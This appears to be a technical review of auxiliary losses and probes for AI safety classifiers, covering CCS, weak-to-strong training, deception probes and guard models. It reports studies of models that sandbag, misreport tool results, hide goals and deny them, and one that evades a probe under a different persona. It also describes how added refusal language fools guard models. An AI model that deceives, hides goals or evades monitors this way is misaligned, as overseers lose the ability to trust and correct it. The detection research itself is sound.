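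Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is only weak evidence that CCS stays accurate when a model's outputs are false. Correctly answered questions affected the models' answers in much the same way, so the unfamiliar prompt format may have caused the drop. The study did not test models that were lying.

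### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without detecting truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h achieves the minimum loss. Its two probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

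Their second proof takes any probe, even an imperfect one, and replaces p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋ on an arbitrary set of questions. For example, the pair (0.8, 0.4) becomes (0.2, 0.6), and its consistency loss is still 0.04. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats high and low probabilities symmetrically, as in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues used. Choosing which questions to flip can therefore produce any pattern of answers without changing the loss.

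The proofs place no limits on the probe, but a linear probe can express only some of these patterns. The researchers therefore also tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but its accuracy fell to chance. Many of the probes instead predicted the random word perfectly. When the prompt stated what a character, Alice, thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

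In a third, subtler experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer for companies, because she dislikes capitalism. It did not say what she thought of the final text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

These probes behaved somewhat like ARC's human simulator, since they tracked somebody's belief instead of the truth. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the stated-opinion result has a simpler explanation, as the probe may only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice. That explanation does not fit the third experiment, where the prompt contains no opinion on the text being classified.

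Collin Burns anticipated the general objection, arguing that a language model probably has few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there are probably many such features, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Adding more rules of logic may not help either, since a coherent person's beliefs also obey them. Neither side had counted the features, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that consistency is more useful as an addition to labels than as a replacement.

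### Truth has to be prominent

CCS seems to work mainly when truth is the most prominent difference between the two versions of each question. Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency rule, which used only the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. It was right 70.1% of the time, only 1.1 percentage points less than CCS.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) measured each term's contribution by removing the other. The table gives probe accuracy on Llama 2 7B, averaged over 30 random seeds.

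| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Facts about cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The confidence term accounted for most of the effect, although it has no particular connection to truth. Confident scores require activations that vary widely along the probe's direction, so this term pulls the probe towards the main principal components. This improves the probe if truth is one of those components, but if Alice's opinion is more prominent, the probe detects her opinion instead.

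Schouten and Bloem propose a version of CCS with an exact solution. It finds a direction in which the two activations of each pair nearly cancel, relative to how much activations vary in that direction overall. It is about as accurate as CCS and does not depend on random starting weights. It still cannot distinguish truth from another feature that reverses between "Yes" and "No".

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the normalization instead. It sorts the pairs into clusters and subtracts the averages within each cluster. If the clusters separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, this removes the distraction, but a distraction that does not form clusters would remain.

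The usual normalization has another weakness when harm is rare. Suppose the activation along the truth direction is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a share π of the "Yes" versions are true. After CCS subtracts the average, the remaining variance in this direction is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when half the statements are true but only about 0.04 when 99% are. An unsupervised probe that looks for prominent directions will therefore tend to find a different one when nearly all traffic is safe.

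Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods on data with distracting features, unequal numbers of true and false statements, or questions without a factual answer. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from labelled easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that this would carry over to harder ones. Every existing method did significantly worse on these data than on ordinary data. On a set of politicians' claims, for example, most methods identified political leaning well but truth poorly, even when the prompt was about truth.

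The researchers also combined the two approaches by training probes on labelled easy questions and unlabelled hard ones, which is close to using consistency as an auxiliary objective. The combination sometimes beat the other methods but did not reliably overcome any of the three problems. A likely reason is that easy labels can rule out a distraction only if it leads to wrong answers on the easy questions.

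*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests the limit of this approach with a deliberately impossible task. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked the model only which poem was better. Without labels, the model could not discover this preference. Some company policies are similarly arbitrary, so a classifier that enforces them needs labels or a written rule.

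### The auxiliary confidence loss

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) adds a confidence term to ordinary training on labels. A small "weak" model labels the data and a larger "strong" model trains on those labels, to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. The aim is for the strong model to use what it learned in pretraining to answer correctly where the weak model's labels are wrong.

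Its loss for a yes-or-no question is

L = (1 − α)·CE(p, y_weak) + α·CE(p, ŷ)

where CE is cross-entropy, p is the strong model's probability of "yes", y_weak is the weak model's label, and ŷ is the strong model's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The two terms are equivalent to training on a single blended label, (1 − α)·y_weak + α·ŷ. Suppose the strong model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the weak label is "no". With α = 0.25, the blended label is 0.25 and training pushes the model towards "no". With α = 0.75, it is 0.75 and the model can keep answering "yes".

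The confidence loss helped most when the strong model was far more capable than its supervisor. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, ordinary training recovered about 25% of the performance gap between the supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding the confidence loss raised this to nearly 80%. But none of the study's methods worked in every setting, and reward models trained on weak labels still performed far worse than those trained on good labels.

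Like the confidence term in CCS, this loss is not directly tied to truth. It strengthens whichever answer the strong model already favours, so it helps only if that answer is right more often than the label when the two conflict. Human errors may be harder to correct than a small model's errors. Pretraining text is full of human misconceptions, so a strong model could easily predict what a labeller would get wrong. Its own answer would then match the mistaken label, and the confidence term would reinforce it.

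### Restricting a deception probe's features

A developer can also limit which features a probe may use. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this with deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained the probes on role-playing scenarios in which the model responded honestly or deceptively, then tested them on three other kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task) and false reports about insider trading.

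The researchers found the top 100 principal components of the training activations, then trained probes on different subsets of them. To choose a subset without any data from the new settings, they showed a language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The model described what the component seemed to represent and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would generalize. No component scored above 6, and the probe used only the 19 that scored 6 in both of two runs.

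The table compares this probe's AUROC with those of three other probes. One used the full activations. Another learned its weights from the role-playing data, but its components were chosen using labelled examples from the test setting. The last was trained on data from the test setting.

| Test setting | Full activations | Components rated as general | Components chosen with test labels | Trained on the test setting |
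|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The last column shows that the activations contained the necessary information. Good weights for the right components could also be learned from role-playing data, since choosing about 14 of them raised AUROC on sandbagging from 0.606 to 0.832. The ordinary probe did badly because it relied on components that did not transfer. The language model's ratings recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. On the third test, where the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 and the choice of components mattered little.

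Simpler rules for choosing components worked less well. Keeping those with the largest variance gave much lower scores in both settings in the table. The confidence term in CCS favours high-variance directions, so it could lead a deception probe to use the wrong ones. Keeping the components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily gave about the same results as using the full activations.

This restriction is the limiting case of an auxiliary penalty. Let w_out be the part of the probe's weights outside the chosen components. Adding λ‖w_out‖² to the main loss discourages the probe from using the other components, and as λ grows without limit, the probe approaches the restricted one. A moderate λ would let the probe use a component that the language model rated too low if the labels strongly supported it. The penalty resembles the one that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez applied to irrelevant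 parts of an input, with a language model in place of the human annotator.

Both methods have the weakness that somebody or something must judge in advance which features are relevant. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training dataset, and they compared choices of components, not auxiliary losses, so it is unclear whether a consistency penalty or a trainable layer with an auxiliary head would have done better.

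### Training on more falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, improved deception probes with data alone, using plain cross-entropy and no auxiliary loss. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, which include false answers to follow-up questions, deception games and misreported tool results.

Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same transcript. If a tool reports that a test failed and the assistant later says it passed, a labeller can identify the falsehood without knowing anything about the software. This removes much of the gap between what is true and what the labeller believes, but only for falsehoods that the transcript reveals.

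At test time, the researchers append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and use the difference between the probe's two scores. CCS builds its pairs the same way, but this probe learned from labels which direction means "false".

On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue a hidden task alongside the one the user requested, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. Performance kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset.

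The gains seem to come more from the amount of data than from its variety. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-397B, the researchers kept the number of transcripts fixed and varied the number of families. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one sometimes raised average AUROC, by up to 0.049. The number of families changed average AUROC by at most 0.015 with 15,000 transcripts and 0.005 with 39,000. The test used only one benchmark, SHADE-Arena, so variety could still matter more for other kinds of deception.

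The scores cannot be compared directly with Yoo and Skapars's because the models and tests differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family, and their largest models are at least 50 times the size of Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could combine the two approaches by training on FIBS and restricting the probe to components that seem general.

Few developers will have thousands of confirmed lies by their own model. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained honesty probes with one to ten dishonest examples. Using 340 honest examples instead of an equally small number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.055. The test data came from the same benchmark as the training examples. In a similar experiment on spam, the extra non-spam examples made little difference to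 AUROC on messages from a new source.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also used FIBS to partly test whether a probe had learned more than to predict what a reader would believe. They took two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, although only one had been trained to pursue it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a detector that relied on how convincing the denial looked should have done no better than chance. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

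The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for five of the eight models with hidden goals, but only 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics. A simpler method compared the probabilities that the model itself gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had answered truthfully. It did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

One of these models recommended a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denied doing so. It behaved normally with users on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. The model also denied the goal when free users asked about it, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. Farquhar and colleagues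 raised a similar problem about distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would probably miss the hidden goal.

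## How auxiliary objectives introduce new shortcuts

An auxiliary objective can make a safety classifier worse than it would have been without one. This can happen in three ways.

The auxiliary label may be contaminated, meaning that it follows a shortcut itself. For example, annotators may choose a "hate" category nearly every time a message names a group. In the two-feature calculation, a contaminated label made a sound classifier follow the shortcut.

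The main head may also rely on a feature that the encoder learned for the auxiliary task. In this case, the auxiliary labels are correct and the encoder learns them well, but the feature correlates with harm only in the training data.

Finally, auxiliary features may displace core features, because an encoder with limited capacity may use it for the auxiliary task and lose information the main task needs.

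The risk extends beyond extra labels. Some correct explanations made language models less accurate in cases where shortcuts fail, and an adversarial loss made a contradiction detector rely more on negation words.

### A constructed example: reading harm from refusals

Suppose a guard model reads a prompt and a chatbot's response, judges whether the prompt is harmful, and also learns to detect refusals. The numbers in this example are invented. The training set contains 1,000 pairs:

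| | Chatbot refused | Chatbot answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless prompt | 50 | 450 |

A guard that labels every refused prompt harmful and every answered prompt harmless is right 90% of the time. It wrongly flags all 50 harmless prompts that the chatbot refused, such as Rao and colleagues' example of a question about how to kill a Python process. It also misses all 50 harmful prompts that the chatbot answered, where the chatbot's own safeguards failed.

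A real guard would probably use both the content of the prompt and whether the response is a refusal. In this training set, a refusal multiplies the odds that the prompt is harmful by 450/50 = 9, and an answer divides them by 9. Suppose that refusals don't depend on the wording among harmful prompts, or among harmless ones. If the wording alone gives a 20% chance of harm, a refusal raises it to 69%, while an answer lowers an 80% chance to 31%. Both adjustments are correct for the training data, so training reinforces them.

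Now suppose that only 100 of 1,000 prompts in deployment are harmful. The chatbot refuses 40 of these and 90 of the 900 harmless prompts. The refusal rule is still 85% accurate, but its recall is 40% and its precision is 31%.

A guard trained only on prompt harm could learn the same rule, because it also reads the response. The refusal task makes this more likely by training the encoder to represent refusals clearly, however the chatbot words them.

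A developer can remove the correlation between refusals and harmful prompts from the data. For 17,821 of WildGuard's synthetic prompts, Rao and colleagues included both a refusal and a compliant response, so in those pairs a refusal doesn't predict whether the prompt is harmful. A developer can also have the prompt head use the features at the prompt's last token, which contain no information about the response in a language model that processes text from left to right.

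### How sharing tasks spreads features

*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) argues that multi-task learning generally risks making a classifier for one task rely on the features of another. The paper considers two yes-or-no tasks, a and b, with separate sets of core features. Their labels agree with probability m, which can differ between training and deployment. The paper proves that unless m is exactly 0.5 in the training data, the best classifier for task a on that data also gives weight to the features of task b.

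When both answers are equally common and the features of task b fully determine its label, those features shift the log-odds of label a by ln(m/(1 − m)). At m = 0.9, the shift is about 2.2, which changes the odds by a factor of 9, as in the refusal example. If m falls to 0.1 in deployment, the same shift is in the wrong direction 90% of the time. Even at m = 0.5, a classifier trained on limited data will give the other task's features some weight by chance.

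This proof describes the best classifier for the data, so it doesn't by itself show that multi-task training is worse. A single-task classifier receives the same inputs and could use the same features. Hu and colleagues argue that the risk is higher with a shared encoder because that encoder has to represent the features of both tasks, whereas a single-task encoder can discard any its task doesn't need.

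They tested this on two synthetic datasets in which the correlation between the labels changed after training. Multi-SEM consists of simulated features, and Multi-MNIST shows two handwritten digits side by side, with one task for each digit. The last column gives the share of the prediction's gradient that falls on features irrelevant to the task.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, shifted data | Gradient on irrelevant features |
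|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SEM, one task | 93.1% | 90.6% | 12.8% |
| Multi-SEM, multi-task | 93.6% | 88.2% | 24.6% |
| Multi-MNIST, one task | 98.1% | 87.4% | 26.1% |
| Multi-MNIST, multi-task | 98.7% | 84.6% | 32.8% |

Multi-task training raised accuracy slightly on the training data but lowered it by two to three points on shifted data. The shared networks fitted the training data well, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the drop. The single-task networks also used irrelevant features, so sharing made an existing problem worse.

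#### The remedy

Hu and colleagues' remedy, MT-CRL, replaces the single encoder with several modules and learns a weight for how much each task uses each module. It adds penalties that keep the modules' outputs uncorrelated and limit how many modules each task uses. A further penalty compares two sets of data, in their case the training and validation sets:

L_inv = Σ_t Σ_e (1/E)·‖g_t,e − ḡ_t‖²

Here g_t,e is the gradient of task t's loss on dataset e with respect to the module weights, ḡ_t is its average over the datasets, and E is the number of datasets. If using a module more would reduce the loss on one dataset but raise it on the other, the gradients differ and the penalty is large.

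MT-CRL improved on ordinary multi-task learning by an average of 5.5% across five benchmarks covering images and film ratings. Without the gradient penalty, it improved by 3.0%. Two simpler existing methods, which adjust conflicting gradients between tasks, each improved by 3.5%, about two points less than MT-CRL.

The film data contain a clear case of borrowing. One module helped identify children's films in the training set but hurt performance on the validation set. Its most influential title words included "strip" and "die". Hu and colleagues suggest that it had learned about crime and war films, whose titles share words such as "club" with some children's films. With MT-CRL, the influential words included "Alice" and "Jungle".

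Multi-task learning was still usually worthwhile, since single-task training beat the ordinary multi-task version on only two of the five benchmarks and was 2.7% worse on average. The remedy also needs labelled validation data in which the correlations between tasks differ from those in the training data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks don't specify how these correlations change, so they imitated such changes by splitting the data on attributes such as a film's release date.

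### Refusals in real guard models

Guard models do misuse refusals as a shortcut, although the measured problem is in judging whether responses are harmful, not prompts. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found 10,651 refusals among the responses to harmful prompts in WildGuard's data, all labeled "harmless". A response can contain both a refusal and harmful content, but this part of the dataset has no such example. The matched responses that protect the prompt verdict from this shortcut therefore do not protect the response verdict.

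When the researchers added refusal language to harmful responses, many guards reclassified them as harmless, even though the harmful content remained. Adding unrelated sentences had much less effect on the guards trained on WildGuard's data. Those guards and others trained on a similar dataset were easier to mislead than guards trained on AEGIS2.0, whose safe responses include more redirections and explanations of the danger. The guards also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data caused the difference.

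It also does not prove that the refusal task causes the weakness, which Llama Guard 3 showed despite having no refusal verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) concludes that general-purpose language models used as safety judges are not robust to superficial cues, and apologies are among the cues it examines. Among the five guards that do give refusal verdicts, only 19% to 66% of the mistaken changes in the harm verdict came with a change in the refusal verdict. A direct test would add refusals to harmful responses and compare WildGuard with the version that Rao and colleagues trained on response harm alone.

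Feng and colleagues also found that a guard can recognise refusals without treating them as proof of safety. They identified the attention heads and neurons that made a guard change its verdict, and switched them off without retraining. Across seven guards, this reduced the failures on WildGuard's test set by about 79%, while F1 for detecting genuine refusals changed by at most 2.1 points. Developers could also add the missing examples to the training data, namely refusals that are followed by harmful content and labelled as harmful.

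### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

In *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019) found that training a toxicity classifier to also predict which groups a comment mentions helped, even though group names are a well-known shortcut to "toxic". They trained networks on about 1.8 million online comments and measured AUROC separately for comments mentioning each of nine groups. A combined score that gives extra weight to the groups where a model does worst was 0.9407 for the multi-task model and 0.9325 for the best single-task model. Predicting subtypes of toxicity, such as threats and insults, did not improve the score, which was 0.9317.

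The multi-task model's gain may come from its separate output for identity, which can help a network learn to distinguish mentioning a group from attacking it. But the model's loss also tripled the weight of non-toxic comments that mention an identity. Among comments mentioning Black people, 19.7% were toxic, compared with about 8% of all comments. The tripled weight reduces the effective toxic share to 7.6%, which removes most of the correlation between mentioning Black people and toxicity. This reweighting could account for the whole gain, and Vaidya and colleagues didn't test it without the identity task.

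### When features compete for space

A small calculation shows how crowding out works. Suppose the main label equals a core feature c and the auxiliary label equals an unrelated feature s, both with mean zero and variance 1. The encoder can pass on only one number, cos(θ)·c + sin(θ)·s, and each head multiplies this number by its own weight. With the best weights, the total squared error is

L = sin²θ + λ·cos²θ

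If λ is below 1, the minimum is at θ = 0 and the encoder keeps only c. If λ is above 1, it keeps only s, and no main head can recover c. An encoder that can output two numbers keeps both features and has no error at any λ.

*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) analyses the general case by limiting how much information about the input the shared features can carry. Related tasks can use the same information, while weakly related ones compete for the limited capacity, which makes negative transfer unavoidable. In experiments, *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) found less interference in larger networks. However, *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) found a pair of tasks for which negative transfer persisted as the network grew wider, so limited capacity cannot explain every failure.

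An easy auxiliary task could also make the feature it relies on more prominent without removing the core feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that easy features accounted for more of the variation in a network's activations than hard ones, even when the network had learned the hard feature first. Refusals are usually much easier to recognise than harm, so an auxiliary task that predicts refusals could have this effect. If training penalises large weights, the main head also incurs a smaller penalty for using a prominent refusal feature, because it can do so with smaller weights.

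Limited capacity can be useful when the auxiliary task favours the core feature. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, studied tasks that reconstruct an input from a noisy copy. In their simplest model, the best weight for reconstructing a feature is

w = (σ² + μ²)/(σ² + μ² + σ_noise²)

where σ² is the feature's variance within each class, ±μ are its class averages and σ_noise² is the variance of the added noise. In their simulation, the core feature has σ² = 0.6 and the shortcut has σ² = 0.1. With μ = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the weights are 0.62 and 0.52. Reconstruction therefore favours the more variable core feature, while the classification task favours the more consistent shortcut. This preference affected the shared layer only when its capacity was small, because a large layer could represent both features.

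Kulkarni and colleagues also kept a masked-word prediction loss while training a toxicity classifier on a small dataset. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 51.6% to 58.3%, but each figure had a reported spread of about six points. The equivalent loss made no difference on a bird-recognition task. They then penalized the activations of the shared layer to limit its capacity, which gave more consistent gains.

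### Telling the failures apart

All three failures cause errors on what Wang and Culotta call the minority group, the test examples in which a shortcut predicts the wrong label. In the refusal example, these are the refused harmless prompts and the answered harmful ones. A developer should first measure accuracy on this group with and without the auxiliary loss. If the loss lowers accuracy, three changes can help identify the cause, and the table gives the expected result of each. Balanced data are labelled examples in which the suspect feature does not predict harm.

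| Failure | Correct the auxiliary labels | Retrain the main head on balanced data | Widen the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated label | Fewer errors | Fewer errors if the core feature survived | Little change |
| Borrowed feature | Little change | Fewer errors | Little change |
| Crowding out | Little change | Little change | Fewer errors |

Retraining the head takes little compute because the encoder stays frozen. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) presents it as a remedy as well as a test. If retraining works, the encoder still contained the core feature and the old head was using the wrong one.

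An auxiliary objective may fail because of distorted features as well as crowding out. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a toxicity classifier on data in which every comment containing the word "people" was toxic. Before training, the words with features closest to those of "people" included "women" and "citizens". Afterwards, they were mostly insults and swear words. Training had changed how the encoder represented the word, so a new head would receive distorted features even if the encoder had plenty of capacity.

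Chew and colleagues measured this distortion by using a classifier trained on unbiased data to score how much the toxicity of the nearest words changed. An auxiliary penalty that kept each token's features close to those of the pretrained model reduced the change from 28.7 points to 1.9 points.

Measuring how well the encoder represents a suspect feature is not enough to show that the classifier uses it as a shortcut. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with an auxiliary head that predicted the patient's age. They trained five models at each of 25 strengths of the age head's gradient, including negative values that remove information about age.

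Representing patients' ages did little harm unless age also predicted the label. In a dataset where patients with the condition were on average 11 years older than those without it, models that represented age better had less equal error rates across ages (a rank correlation of 0.67). When the researchers balanced the ages, the relationship was not significant. Among models that represented age about equally well, performance differed by 47% per decade of age in the unbalanced dataset and by 1.6% in the balanced one.

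The same test would also work for a guard model with a refusal head. A developer could train it with several strengths of the refusal gradient and plot errors on over-refused prompts against refusal-detection accuracy. If the errors don't change, something other than the refusal objective is probably causing them.

### Side information as an input or a target

Some auxiliary information comes from outside the text, such as how often other users have reported the sender. A developer could give it to the classifier as an extra input or train the classifier to predict it. Xie and colleagues compared these options in their satellite and face experiments. The cropland task used location and extra satellite bands as auxiliary information, and its OOD test used different US states. The land cover task used climate data and was tested on Africa. The face task used attributes such as makeup and was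 tested on photographs of people in hats. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Use of side information | Cropland, familiar | Cropland, OOD | Land cover, familiar | Land cover, OOD | Faces, familiar | Faces, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 90.3 | 75.9 | 58.3 | 90.5 | 72.6 |
| Input | 95.3 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 54.8 | 92.4 | 77.4 |
| Target | 95.1 | 91.6 | 72.5 | 61.0 | 94.0 | 77.7 |
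| Combined (In-N-Out) | 95.5 | 91.9 | 77.4 | 61.5 | 93.4 | 79.4 |

Using the side information as an input lowered OOD accuracy by 6.1 points on cropland and 3.5 points on land cover, but raised it on faces. When the model was instead trained to predict the side information, accuracy fell only on in-distribution land-cover data, by 3.4 points.

Their linear theory explains the difference. With w for the shared features that the input x determines and u for the hidden factors that x does not reveal, the main label y and the side information z are

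y = θ_w·w + θ_u·u + noise and z = A·w + C·u

A model that receives both x and z can infer u, so with enough examples it predicts y better on data from the training distribution. But it learns the weight on z from limited data, and a small error in that weight matters more if z varies more in deployment. If z is a single number with mean zero and its weight is off by 0.1, the squared error rises by 0.01 when z has a variance of 1, and by 1 when the variance is 100. Xie and colleagues proved that, for some problems, there is always a test distribution on which this model does worse than one that ignores z, however many training examples it has. A model that predicts z during training, instead of taking it as an input, avoids this error.

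The theory also assumes that x and u are independent. Under the theory, harm comes only from imprecise weights, because the equations for y and z stay the same in deployment.

In-N-Out uses the side information z as both an input and a prediction target. One model receives z as an input and labels additional familiar examples, where it is reliable. These labels then help fine-tune a second model, which has learned to predict z and doesn't need it as an input.

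Side information can contaminate a classifier even when it is used as a target rather than an input. If users report speakers of one dialect more often for the same behaviour, a classifier trained to predict reports from text will learn to recognise the dialect. The main head could then use that feature. Xie and colleagues' cropland results also depended on which side information they used. Location coordinates used as inputs gave the best accuracy on familiar data but did not transfer to new states. The extra satellite bands alone raised OOD accuracy by 1.5 points.

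## Choosing auxiliary objectives and their weights

### Choosing the task

A developer can choose an auxiliary task by judgement, measure how candidate tasks affect the main one, or have a program invent a task. Judgement takes almost no effort, and researchers have used it to choose emotion, stance and harm categories. Experiments in computer vision suggest it is not very reliable.

Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained networks on every combination of five tasks, using images of about 600 buildings. In small networks, pairing depth estimation with estimating which way each surface faces slightly reduced average performance compared with giving each task its own network of half the size, although both tasks concern three-dimensional shape and an expert might well pair them. The best pair was surface direction and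 edge detection. Similarity was a better guide in a second set of tasks, where four similar 3D tasks mostly improved one another's performance.

Training a network to predict surface direction improved its performance on the other task in 15 of 16 pairings, but its predictions of surface direction usually got worse. An auxiliary task can therefore be useful even if the network does badly at it.

Testing every combination of tasks takes a lot of compute. Five tasks have 31 combinations, and a developer with one main task and ten candidate auxiliary tasks would need 1,024 training runs. Standley and colleagues cut training about twentyfold by stopping each network early, but the early results correlated only moderately with the final ones (0.49).

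The results also depended on network size. Training edge detection alongside semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel by object type, made edge detection 35% worse in small networks and 28% better in large ones. Across all pairs, the effects in small and large networks had a correlation of only 0.08. A developer can't assume that a task that helps a small guard model will also help a large one.

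Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, need only one training run to compare tasks. They train all the tasks together and regularly measure the affinity of each task i for each other task j:

Z = 1 − L_j(after a step on task i)/L_j(before the step)

If a step on the refusal loss lowers the main loss from 0.400 to 0.396, a 1% drop, the affinity is 0.01. Averaging these values over training gives a score for each pair of objectives. On five image tasks, this method used 2,008 fewer GPU hours than an approximate version of Standley and colleagues' search, saving about $6,100.

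The scores were useful but imperfect. For nine facial attributes, the method beat a random choice seven times, including two where it picked the best partner, but it picked the worst partner once. The best groupings also changed when Fifty and colleagues doubled the learning rate or halved the batch size, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement after changing the training setup. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) refines such gradient-based scores with predictors trained on the measured gains of a few task groups.

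Affinities measured on validation data had a correlation of 0.98 with those measured on training data. The two datasets came from the same distribution, so neither measurement can show whether an auxiliary task makes the classifier more likely to learn a shortcut. A developer could instead measure the main loss on a batch from a source not used in training.

The two-feature example, with a core feature c that is 90% reliable and a shortcut s that is 95% reliable, shows why this could work. At the minimum of the main loss, the training gradient is zero, so a tiny step on either auxiliary task seems to leave the main loss unchanged. But on data where the shortcut reverses, the inner product of the main and auxiliary gradients is 1.74 if the auxiliary target is c and −0.85 if it is s, so the affinity would correctly favour c.

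Programs can also generate auxiliary tasks. In *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025) trained an agent to give each training image an extra label, and rewarded the agent when a network trained on those labels did better at the main task, sorting CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad classes. Accuracy was 71.9% with no auxiliary task, 75.5% with the dataset's own 100 finer classes as auxiliary labels, and 76.2% with the agent's labels. The existing labels therefore gave about 85% of the gain that the agent's labels did. The whole study took 800 to 900 GPU hours.

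The reward used images from the training set, so an agent that labelled text in this way could earn the reward by labelling a shortcut. Goldfeder and colleagues tested only on images like the training images, as did Fifty and colleagues. Standley and colleagues tested on new buildings from the same dataset. None of these experiments shows that a method can find tasks that help on data from unfamiliar sources.

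### Choosing the weight

The simplest way to choose λ is to train with several values and keep the one that does best on validation data. The useful range depends on the size of the losses and gradients, so the search should cover several powers of ten. A theoretical optimum such as √2 − 1 can't replace this search because it applies only to an idealized network.

Searching for good weights takes much more compute as the number of auxiliary tasks grows. Trying every combination of five weights for each of four tasks takes 625 runs, before any tuning of the learning rate. Several methods therefore adjust the weights during training.

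#### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, give each task a noise parameter σ and train it with the network. For tasks that predict a number, they assume that the labels have Gaussian noise with variance σ². The negative log-likelihood is then

L/(2σ²) + log σ

up to a constant. For classification, they divide the network's raw scores by σ² and use an approximation to get L/σ² + log σ. In both cases, a larger σ reduces the task's weight, and the log σ term stops σ from growing without limit.

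Holding L fixed and choosing the best σ gives a weight of 1/(2L) in both cases. Training then effectively minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the losses, so halving any one loss lowers that sum by the same amount. The guard model LEG uses this method to balance its prompt and word labels.

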